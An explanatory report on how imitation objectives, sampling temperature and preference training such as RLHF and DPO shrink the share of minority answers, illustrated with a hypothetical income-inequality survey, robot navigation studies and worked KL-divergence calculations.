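# How mode-seeking imitation suppresses minority behaviors and opinions

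## What is lost when a system imitates only the most common human response?

Mode-seeking imitation is a way of learning from people in which a system concentrates on their most common response to a situation and drops the rarer ones. The name comes from statistics, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. The problem arises for robots that learn to move from recorded demonstrations, and for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from human text. The people these systems copy do not all respond alike. A thousand people asked the same question will give several different answers. The shares of people who give each answer form a response distribution, and a faithful imitator would have to copy all of it.

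*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of respondents choose a higher minimum wage (A), 20% wider access to education and job training (B), 15% a universal basic income (C), and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation (D).

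A program that has to guess what one randomly chosen respondent answered does best by always guessing A, which is right 55% of the time. A program that gave each answer as often as people do would match a random respondent only 37.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10²). Always giving A is therefore the better imitation when answers are judged one at a time, but it is a poor one over a thousand answers, because it never gives the views of the other 45% of people. In Slocum and colleagues' slightly milder version, a model that puts 99% of its probability on A would give B, C or D about ten times in a thousand. No single answer looks wrong, so the loss shows only when someone collects many answers to the same question and compares them with the human shares.

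In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to walk among obstacles from about 10,000 recorded routes, some of which pass a given obstacle on the left and some on the right. Behavior cloning, the simplest method of imitation, here fits one action to each situation, and the best fit to a mixture of left and right is their average, which leads into the obstacle. Their system instead lists the open passages and always takes the one it rates most probable. It succeeded in over 95% of simulated test cases. Ignoring the less probable passages is harmless for a robot, because either side of the obstacle leads to the goal and nobody has a stake in which side it takes.

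Style is a less clear-cut case. One person declines an invitation with a blunt "No, thanks" and another with a polite paragraph of regret, but both replies answer the invitation. Readers also differ in which style they prefer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of human ratings in which several people compared the same pair of chatbot responses, and found that raters diverged on over 30% of the pairs. In one pair, both responses addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, but one gave a list of factors and ran to 356 words, while the other was 53 words long. A system that learns only the majority's taste in style will give everyone the same length and layout, including the many people who would have picked the other response.

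### Minority answers, mistakes and noise

Some rare responses are not worth preserving. Most of the 10% who chose D in the survey may believe that lower taxes on the wealthy create jobs and so narrow the gap. But one respondent may have misread "reduce" as "increase", and another may have clicked at random while watching television, and the data file records D for all of them.

In this report, a minority response is one that fewer people give but that they mean and can give reasons for. An error is an answer that the person would take back after rereading the question. Noise is chance variation, so the same person might answer differently next week without having changed her mind. The literature draws these lines in different places. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts both inattention and mistakes as noise, and uses "signal" only for disagreement that comes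 from people's beliefs and experience. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests the views cannot all hold.

Errors and noise need separate names because they affect pooled answers differently. If 8% of respondents click at random among four options, each option gains about two percentage points, so two of D's ten points are noise and the order of the options stays the same. A misreading that many people share pushes them toward the same option and can even make it the majority answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among people who label training data, point out that on complex tasks the true experts may be outnumbered. A majority vote then discards the right answer.

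Stable differences between people are distinct from noise in one person's answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who watches three hours of television a day but, when surveyed twice, reports two hours once and four hours the other time. Her neighbor watches none. The gap between her two reports is noise, but she and her neighbor really do differ in how much they watch. According to the paper, machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement as noise, including real differences like this one.

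Counting answers is not enough to tell these apart. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked people whether they stood by their answers. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, briefly explaining every label. A month or more later, each annotator judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written which. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it.

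By that test, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) contained an error. After the researchers removed the errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, down from about 1.8, so a good deal of the variation was real. Both the error rate and the number of labels per item should be higher than in ordinary data, because the researchers drew their items from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The test also leaves some cases in doubt. In one text, the price of a newspaper insert was "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and an annotator marked the text as contradicting the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotator later withdrew the label, but two of the three colleagues found the reasoning sound.

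One person's answers can also be very noisy. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label 200 short texts and then label them again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier labels 74% of the time and each other's 67% of the time, so they contradicted themselves nearly as often as each other. The study is small, and it used texts already known to divide annotators. The researchers had also hoped that comparing the two rates would separate matters of opinion from ambiguous texts, but their own check did not support this.

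Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in the ratings used to train chatbots is worth keeping. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and they cite earlier work that attributes much of this to random noise. Where that is right, favoring the majority reduces the noise. Zhang and colleagues, however, read samples of the disagreements in their two datasets by hand and found that over 75% involved things like length, complexity or a request that could be read in more than one way. Factual or other errors in the responses, which some raters miss or weigh less heavily, played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. Both accounts could be right, since the datasets differ, but Zhang and colleagues did examine what the raters disagreed about.

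Whether concentrating on the most common answer does harm therefore depends on the question. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept it. It is reasonable if it has suggestive evidence or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. When people are asked for 17 times 6, those who depart from the most common answer have probably made a mistake, so a system that always gave that answer would improve on the people it learned from. On income inequality there are several reasonable answers, and always giving the most common one removes the views of 45% of the respondents. In both cases a researcher would find that the model's answers vary less than people's, but this is evidence of a loss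 only if there is reason to think the missing answers were legitimate.

### How a language model comes to give an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers make a language model. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an immense amount of text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that could continue it, and training adjusts the model whenever it gave the actual continuation too little probability. The result is called a base model.

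A base model already holds something like a response distribution. If its training text contains many proposals for reducing inequality, it should give some probability to each of the four remedies, roughly in proportion to how often the text recommends it. Sorensen and colleagues argue more generally that this kind of training encourages a model to learn how a population talks. That population is the people who wrote the training text, and prolific writers count for more in it than people who rarely write.

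Base models make poor assistants. A base model may follow a question with another question, because questions often come in series in ordinary text, as *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes. Developers therefore add supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts text but trains on a smaller set of curated dialogues where a user asks something and an assistant answers well. If the curators include only one answer to the inequality question, the model trains on only that answer at this stage, however many were in its earlier training data.

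The next stage is preference training, most often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Slocum and colleagues describe in three steps. First, people compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Second, a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response. Third, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. RLHF changes the aim of training from resembling text that people wrote, as in pre-training and fine-tuning, to producing what the reward model scores highest, whether or not people would have written it in those proportions. Developers also use reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a checker can verify the result. These tasks have a correct answer, and the model is meant to settle on it.

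The last step happens each time someone uses the model. The software uses the model's probabilities to select the next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. It can draw at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable fragment. A setting called temperature makes the random draw more or less even. Suppose A is the most probable answer and B has a probability of 20%. With random draws, about one user in five gets B. If the software always takes the most probable answer, every user gets A, even though the model is the same.

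### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

In the survey, A is the dominant mode, and B, C and D are smaller ones. Routes around an obstacle have two modes, left and right, with a gap between them where nobody walks. How an imitator treats the smaller modes depends partly on its objective, the measure of mismatch that training tries to reduce. A mode-seeking objective barely penalizes a system that fits one or a few modes and leaves out the rest. A mode-covering objective heavily penalizes giving little probability to anything people do.

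Trying to cover every demonstrated behavior can also fail. In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) consider demonstrators who avoid a tree by turning left half the time and right the other half. Their learner can aim in only one direction, with a fixed amount of scatter, so it cannot reproduce both turns. With a mode-seeking objective, it settles on one side. A mode-covering objective penalizes it for neglecting either side, so it aims between them and often hits the tree. Ke and colleagues therefore recommend the mode-seeking objective and argue that one good way of acting is enough in many tasks. They add that some of the variety in demonstrations comes from awkward control equipment and differences in skill, which there is little reason for a robot to copy.

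This argument holds for the tree but applies poorly to the survey, where there is no invalid answer between A and B. A model can put 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% on the four options and still produce only answers that respondents gave, so covering all four does little harm, while dropping three leaves out nearly half the respondents. Free text falls somewhere between the two cases, because a model that spreads its probability too widely will also produce garbled sentences. A large language model is also far more flexible than the learner in the tree example and can represent many peaks at once. Whether training preserves those peaks depends partly on whether the objective averages the mismatch over what people do or over what the system does.

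## When does an imitation objective drop the rarer ways of acting?

Many imitation methods measure the mismatch between people and model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The calculation starts from one ratio for each response: the share of people who give it, divided by the share of the model's answers that it makes up. The logarithm of this ratio is zero where the two shares agree and moves away from zero as they part. KL divergence averages the logarithms into a single number. Forward KL weights each response by how often people give it. Reverse KL weights it by how often the model gives it, and turns the ratio upside down so that the total again cannot fall below zero. With P(x) for the human share of a response x and M(x) for the model's share:

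Forward KL = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / M(x) )

Reverse KL = Σ M(x) × ln( M(x) / P(x) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a model answers the income survey with A 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% evenly among B, C and D.

| Answer | People | Model | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 99% | −0.32 | +0.58 |
| B | 20% | 0.33% | +0.82 | −0.01 |
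| C | 15% | 0.33% | +0.57 | −0.01 |
| D | 10% | 0.33% | +0.34 | −0.01 |
| Total | | | 1.41 | 0.54 |

People give B 60 times as often as the model does. Forward KL weights this shortfall by the human probability of B, which is 20%, while reverse KL weights it by the model's probability of B, which is a third of one percent. Nearly all of the reverse KL of 0.54 nats therefore comes from the model giving A more often than people do.

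The gap widens if the model never answers D and answers B and C 0.5% of the time each. Forward KL is then infinite, because it divides by the model's zero probability for an answer that 10% of people give, while reverse KL stays at about 0.55.

A model that copies everyone else in the right proportions and omits only the D respondents has a reverse KL of −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats. Omitting a group of 1% gives a reverse KL of 0.01 nats. Forward KL is similarly small for the opposite fault. If 5% of a model's answers are a proposal that no respondent made, and the rest are divided correctly, its forward KL is only 0.05 nats, while its reverse KL is infinite.

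Training a model to predict recorded examples amounts to minimizing forward KL, because the examples appear as often as people produce them. This is true of behavior cloning, as Ke and colleagues show, and of pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on preference training, contrasts this with reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which minimizes a reverse KL.

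Reinforcement learning can sometimes preserve variety that fine-tuning destroys. When a model learns something new, according to the book, forward KL spreads the model's probability over the new examples and draws it away from what the model could do before, while reverse KL can shift one mode toward the new target and leave the old one unchanged. Forward KL protects only the responses in the data it averages over, so it cannot protect an answer that the curators left out of the fine-tuning examples.

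### What a limited learner keeps

Neither divergence makes a model drop anything if the model can match the human shares exactly. Both are zero at an exact match and positive everywhere else, so a learner that can set all four survey probabilities freely has the same best solution under either one, which is 55, 20, 15 and 10%. The choice of divergence matters when the learner cannot match the shares, or has not matched them yet. Arenz and Neumann (2020) make a related point in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* about gradients, the directions in which an objective pushes the learner during training. The gradients of the two objectives are the same only once training has converged and the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly.

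At the other extreme is a learner that can represent just one of several separate modes. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, a paper on faster video generation, prove which mode such a learner picks under reverse KL. Suppose that the modes do not overlap, that mode j holds a share w of all human responses, and that Pⱼ(x) describes how responses spread within it. Inside mode j no other mode contributes, so P(x) = w × Pⱼ(x). A learner that copies mode j perfectly has M(x) = Pⱼ(x). The ratio M(x)/P(x) is therefore 1/w for every response the learner gives, and the average of a constant is that constant:

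Reverse KL = ln(1/w) = −ln w

Copying a larger mode gives a smaller divergence. If 70% of people pass an obstacle on the left and 30% on the right, the divergence is 0.36 nats for copying the left and 1.20 for copying the right, so the learner always goes left. Even with a 51% to 49% split, the divergences are 0.67 and 0.71, and the learner still never copies the 49%. Only the weight of the chosen mode enters the formula, so it doesn't matter whether the people left out form one large group or thirty small ones.

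The learner may copy a smaller mode if it fits the largest one badly. When it copies one mode imperfectly, the reverse KL is −ln w, where w is the mode's weight, plus the mismatch within the mode. In the 70/30 case, −ln w is 0.85 nats lower for the larger mode. If that mode's routes are so scattered that the learner's mismatch is over 0.85 nats greater there than in the compact 30% mode, the learner copies the 30% mode instead.

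Forward KL can't rank the choices of a learner limited to one mode, because every mode leaves out something people do, which makes the divergence infinite. A learner that can spread its probability at all will do so under forward KL, even onto actions nobody takes.

It is unclear how limited a language model is in this sense. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it can match every distribution. A model can produce one fixed text by putting high probability on the right fragment at each position, but to produce all acceptable texts in the right proportions, it has to coordinate its probabilities at every point where the text could branch. The paper cites earlier work proving that language models cannot match some of these distributions. It therefore predicts that reward training with a weak pull toward the original model will tend to concentrate the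 model's outputs, though it calls this prediction qualitative. The difficulty applies to long texts. A single-letter survey answer with four options has one branching point, and any language model can represent its four probabilities, so if a model gets them wrong, the cause is its data or its training.

### The robotics case for keeping one mode

Ke and colleagues tested their argument for picking one side of the tree. They used two problems small enough that they could compute the divergence of every available policy.

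In the first problem, an expert takes action a or b with equal probability and never takes c. The learner can always take a, always take b, or use a random mix of the two that also takes c some of the time. Reverse KL selected a single action, except when the researchers set the noise in the policies high. Forward KL selected the mix, even though it includes an action the expert never took, because leaving out b would have made the divergence infinite. In the second problem, the expert crosses a three-by-three grid by going around an undesirable center on either side. Reverse KL again selected one side, and forward KL selected a policy in between. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained policies step by step instead of listing them all. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages over both the expert's behavior and the learner's, gave results like forward KL's in these tests,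 though Ke and colleagues expect it to behave like either one depending on the task.

Their larger experiments provide little evidence about rare behavior, because the demonstrations came from a trained program with only one way of moving, so there was no second mode to drop. They trained six simulated bodies to move and compared reverse KL with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Reverse KL earned a higher reward on three of the bodies and about the same on the others. The researchers also had to mix in some of the task's true reward before either method trained reliably.

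Reverse KL is also harder to use in practice than forward KL, which needs only recorded examples. Reverse KL requires an estimate of how likely a person would have been to do what the learner just did, and recordings don't contain that. Ke and colleagues get the estimate from a second network that learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, and they warn that an accurate estimate may take exponentially many examples. Limited data especially hurts rare behavior. Something that 1% of people do has a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 recordings. The recordings then don't distinguish it from something people never do, which is what reverse KL penalizes most.

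### When the rarer response is somebody's opinion

The robotics argument depends on indifference. Ke and colleagues apply it to tasks where the expert "has no clear preference between different choices". Someone who walked around the tree on the left would have been content to see the robot go right, because both routes reach the same goal. But a respondent who chose a basic income would not accept "a higher minimum wage" as another way of giving her answer. The survey asked for the opinion itself, so there is no further goal that both answers serve.

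The survey's options have no obstacle between them, and a language model can represent all four, so the only remaining argument for mode-seeking is that it protects against invented answers. That protection is useful in free text, where it discourages a model from presenting views that nobody holds as public opinion. But a designer can penalize invented answers without keeping the penalty for omitting real ones low.

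It also matters who is left out. When a model follows the largest-mode rule on a question of opinion, it always omits people with less common views, and it omits the same people every time someone asks. Ke and colleagues' argument therefore mostly fails for opinions. It holds up better for style, at least where a user needs one adequate reply and does not much mind which.

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a robot arm can often bring its hand to the same place with its joints in quite different positions. A robot that has dropped all but one of these modes has no alternative if an obstacle or a joint limit rules out the one it kept.

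### Policies built to keep several modes

*Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) presents a method meant to keep the safety of reverse KL without its omissions. The method gives every recorded example a weight, then alternates between training a policy on the weighted examples and shifting weight toward the examples the policy fits well. A single simple policy trained this way avoids the dangerous averages but ends up ignoring most of the data. The researchers therefore trained 50 policies together, each with its own weights, and added a term that steers each policy away from examples that another already covers.

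They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to get past six obstacles. There were 24 possible routes, and people had demonstrated each one four times. The arm succeeded in 85.5% of runs, with a diversity of 0.93 on a scale where 0 means the same route every time and 1 means all 24 equally often. A competing method, the conditional variational autoencoder, succeeded in 85.3% of runs but had a diversity of only 0.47, a difference that success rates alone would not reveal.

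The advantage did not hold on every task. When the arm had to push two blocks into two target zones, which people had done in four different sequences, the 50 policies succeeded in 52% of runs with a diversity of 0.65. Three of the eight competing methods had higher diversity, up to 0.76, but succeeded slightly less often. The diversity score is also a poor measure of what happens to minority behaviors. It is highest when a policy uses every route equally, which matches the demonstrations here only because the researchers collected equal numbers for each route. If 90% of people had taken the same route, a policy that used all the routes equally would still have scored 1.

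Datres and colleagues studied why policies that can represent several modes still lose them. They looked first at the conditional variational autoencoder, which adds a random code to the policy's input. During training, an encoder network converts the demonstrated action into a code, and a decoder network reconstructs the action from that code and the current scene. In use there is no demonstration to encode, so the system draws a code at random. Training therefore has to keep the encoder's codes close to the distribution used for these draws, and a regularization weight sets how strongly it does so.

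If the weight is too high, the codes for different routes become indistinguishable. To tell apart four equally common routes, a code has to carry ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, of information about the route. Datres and colleagues prove that the information in the code can be at most a constant divided by the regularization weight. They then raised the weight in a simple navigation task with four routes and 1,000 demonstrations:

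| Regularization weight | Information about the route (nats) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.27 | 94% |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 73% |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0% |

In a plot of the codes, the four routes form separate clusters at a weight of 0.01 but a single overlapping cloud at 0.1. Without usable codes, the decoder is no better off than plain behavior cloning, which averaged the routes in the same task and never succeeded. This failure differs from the largest-mode rule because the policy loses the common routes as well as the rare ones. Because all four routes were equally common, the experiment cannot show whether a rare route would have merged into a common one first. ACT, an established method of this type, uses a default weight of 10, which Datres and colleagues expect to leave a policy with only one mode.

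Diffusion and flow policies don't use the code and instead turn random noise directly into an action. But as the noise moves gradually from the region that produces one route to the region that produces another, the output either jumps steeply or passes through actions that belong to neither. In two navigation tasks with 16 routes each, a flow policy reached all or nearly all of the routes but succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs, because much of its output between the routes was invalid.

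A policy can also lose a mode and still perform well. Datres and colleagues had a surgical robot grasp a piece of model bowel on either side of a spot it must not touch, after 45 demonstrations for each side. Plain regression averaged the two grasps and failed in all 20 trials. Another policy collapsed onto one side during training but still succeeded in 85% of its trials. This result supports Ke and colleagues' claim about robots. It also weakens Datres and colleagues' own conclusion that a policy must cover the modes to succeed, which they drew from the navigation tasks, where the failures came from averaging.

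It also means that success rates don't show whether a policy has lost a behavior. Datres and colleagues estimated that five simulated datasets commonly used to evaluate such policies average only 1.0 to 1.2 distinct ways of acting per situation. A high score on these datasets is therefore not evidence that a policy would keep a rarer way of acting.

### Losing the minority at the last step

A model can learn the human shares perfectly and still suppress the smaller ones when it selects an answer. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so after rescaling, the survey shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10% become about 81, 11, 6 and 3%.

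| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The exponent applies to the ratios between the answers' shares. A is 5.5 times as common as D among people, but 30 times as common at a temperature of 0.5, where D drops from one answer in ten to about one in 38. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable option. Temperatures above 1 distort the shares in the other direction, giving D more than its 10% among people.

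These figures hold when the model answers with a single letter. In free text, the software applies the temperature to each token in turn, so the outcome depends on wording as well as opinion. Greedy decoding can then suppress even a majority, if its members phrase their view in more varied ways. Suppose the 55% who favor a higher minimum wage begin their answers in three different ways, with shares of 19%, 18% and 18%, while the 20% who favor education all begin with the same word. If no other opening is more common, greedy decoding will always choose that word, and every user will get an answer about education.

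Whoever runs the model can undo this sharpening by setting the temperature back to 1. Diversity lost in training is harder to restore. For the model that gives A 99% of its answers, a temperature of about 4.4 would bring A down to 55%. But B, C and D would then get 15% each, because the model no longer holds any information about which of them is more common. An answer with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero at every temperature.

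## How does training on human preferences turn a majority into near-unanimity?

Preference training can sharpen a model's answers much as a low temperature does. This sharpening follows from the objective of RLHF, even if the raters are a fair sample of the population and the training works perfectly. Biased raters or faulty training can add to the effect.

### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question, and 80 of them prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model has to turn these votes into a score r for each answer. The usual way is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the outcome of a comparison to the two scores:

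Share preferring A = e^r(A) / ( e^r(A) + e^r(B) )

The share preferring B has the same denominator, so dividing one share by the other leaves only the difference between the scores:

Share preferring A / share preferring B = e^( r(A) − r(B) )

An 80/20 split therefore corresponds to a gap of ln 4, or 1.39. The penalty used to train the reward model is lowest when the predicted share equals the actual one, so with enough data the model will learn this gap.

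The scores still reflect the minority, because the gap of 1.39 converts back to 80% and 20%. That information disappears in the next step, when developers use the scores to train the language model.

### From 80% of raters to a million to one

If the only aim were to maximize average reward, the model would always answer A, the highest-scoring answer, because any other answer would lower the average. The size of the majority makes no difference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51% to 49% split, where the model still ends up giving the majority's answer every time.

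RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning:

Objective = average reward − β × KL(model, reference)

The KL here is the reverse kind, averaged over the model's own answers, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Writing M(x) for the model's probability of an answer x and Ref(x) for the reference model's, the objective is the sum over all answers of

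M(x) × [ r(x) − β × ln( M(x) / Ref(x) ) ]

The reward r(x) is the same thing as β × ln( e^(r(x)/β) ), so it can move inside the logarithm:

−β × M(x) × ln( M(x) / ( Ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) ) )

Apart from a constant, the sum of these terms is −β times the reverse KL between the model and a distribution proportional to Ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β). Since that KL is lowest when the two are identical, the best possible model is

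M(x) = Ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Slocum and colleagues combine this known result with the Bradley-Terry scores. If a share p of raters prefers A, the model's probability of A is proportional to Ref(A) × p^(1/β), and the ratio between the two answers is

M(A) / M(B) = Ref(A) / Ref(B) × ( share preferring A / share preferring B )^(1/β)

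If the reference model gives both answers equally often, only the last factor matters. It raises the raters' 4 to 1 odds to the power 1/β. The odds become 16 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 4¹⁰ to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1, at β = 0.1. The table gives the model's share of A for three sizes of majority.

| β | 51% of raters prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
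| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Applying the exponent to the raters' shares has the same effect as sampling from those shares at a temperature of β.

Slocum and colleagues also prove a version for more than two answers, which applies to the income survey if the raters' comparisons follow the same kind of formula. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favors no answer, B would fall from 20% to about one answer in 25,000, and D from 10% to about one in 25 million. Answers other than A, which 45% of respondents chose, would together fall to about four in every 100,000.

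How much training amplifies a slight preference depends on β. Slocum and colleagues argue that even if people hardly care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the trained model will pick one nearly all the time. That is right at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 a 51/49 split becomes only 60/40. A modest preference that many raters share, such as a taste for familiar wording, still grows considerably.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten, so a developer who rescales the rewards before training also changes the exponent. The calculation applies more directly to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that has the same optimum but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With either method, training may stop well short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces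 the distortion, but point out that training is still moving toward a distorted target.

The same formula can leave B possible but almost never produced. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, since e^(r/β) is never zero, but a probability of one in a million is no use to the 20% of raters who preferred B. If a thousand people ask the question, the chance that even one of them gets B is about 0.1%. B will also hardly ever appear in training that uses the model's own samples, so there is little opportunity to correct its score if it was wrong.

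### Two functions in one penalty

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The formula supports the second account, because B disappears entirely when the penalty is removed and returns when the penalty is strengthened.

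What is right in Slocum and colleagues' diagnosis is that one number controls two different things. The reverse KL is a difference between two terms:

KL(model, reference) = cross-entropy(model, reference) − entropy(model)

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers, and cross-entropy is high when it gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. Raising β rewards spread and ties the model more closely to the reference, so a developer cannot get more variety without losing some of the intended benefit of preference training.

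The Soft Preference Learning method weights the entropy term by α and the cross-entropy term by β, which makes the optimum proportional to Ref(x)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). Ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. Setting α to 1 keeps the raters' shares in their original proportions, and a small β gives the reference model little influence. For example, if α is 1, β is 0.1, 80% of raters prefer A, and the reference model gives A 90% of the time, then the trained model gives A 83% of the time.

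The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. It keeps them in the same order of probability, so a garbled text that was far less likely than a sensible one remains less likely. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, and in a long text the odd choices accumulate until the result is unreadable.

Slocum and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons of chatbot responses. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. On all nine pairs, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature. On six, it also beat three sampling rules that cut off improbable tokens. Some of the scores, including two of the three diversity measures, came from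 other language models.

Quality did fall as diversity rose. The clearest figures come from a separate experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which a problem counts as solved if any of the attempts is correct. The ratio α/β was only 1.1:

| GSM8K problems | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft Preference Learning, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft Preference Learning, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
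| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Varied attempts helped on hard problems when there were many attempts, but variety lowered performance by ten percentage points when the user wanted a single answer to an easy problem. When the researchers used a sampling rule called min-p with both methods, the advantage on hard problems became mixed. DPO did best on GSM8K, and Soft Preference Learning did best on a harder set.

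At the β of 0.1 used in these experiments, proportional answers would require an α/β of 10. Slocum and colleagues trained models with ratios up to 11 but found that the method performs best somewhere between the ordinary setting and the proportional one. The mathematics results don't show how much a model would lose on questions of opinion, which have no single correct answer. To test opinions, the researchers had their models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. At a ratio of 2, the responses varied in stance about as much as DPO's at a temperature of 1.4 and were more coherent. The researchers measured how widely the stances varied but didn't compare them with those of any population.

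### The reference model's own imbalance

The 80/20 calculation assumed that the reference model gives both answers equally often, but a real reference model will usually favor one. Xiao and colleagues examine this case. At β = 1, where the exponent does no sharpening, the trained model's ratio is the raters' ratio multiplied by the reference model's. If raters are evenly split and the reference model gives A 90% of the time, the trained model also gives A 90% of the time. If 80% of raters prefer A but the reference model gives it only 1% of the time, the trained model gives it about 4% of the time, so the majority's answer nearly disappears.

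Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence relative to the raters' votes, but it also exaggerates the majority's lead. In the last example, β = 0.1 gives A a lead of more than 10,000 to 1. Standard RLHF reproduces the raters' shares in every case only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability, which no trained language model does.

Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards the minority's preference. In their analysis, this happens when the reference model gives one of two responses almost all the probability, so that the raters' votes can hardly change the outcome. To see how often the split is this uneven, they generated two responses to each prompt with the openly available language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the probabilities. For most pairs, one response had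 nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even.

This result is weaker evidence about opinions than it may seem. Xiao and colleagues note that the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks rapidly with length. If each token has a probability of one half, a text of 100 tokens is about 10¹⁵ times less probable than one of 50. But countless texts can express the same view, and the probability of the view is the sum of their probabilities. Two responses can therefore differ enormously in probability even if the model expresses the views in them about equally often.

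Their fix removes the reference model from the objective and adds a penalty chosen so that the optimal model reproduces the shares implied by the reward model. They prove that this penalty must be ln M(x), apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. On average, subtracting it is the same as adding the model's entropy with a weight of exactly 1. They call the result preference matching. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one.

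In practice, the first version produced unreadable text. The reference model had kept the language natural. Without it, the entropy term spread probability over meaningless strings of tokens, which vastly outnumber sensible sentences and which the reward model had not learned to score. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which is usually low for natural text, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept the new term only for text to which the reference model gives a high enough probability, and used the ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

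To test this version, they measured how far the trained model's preferences between two responses were from the reward model's, with zero as a perfect match:

| Model and method | Distance from the reward model | Perplexity | Entropy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, preference matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | 1.16 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 110 |
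| OPT-1.3B, preference matching | 0.68 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 229 |

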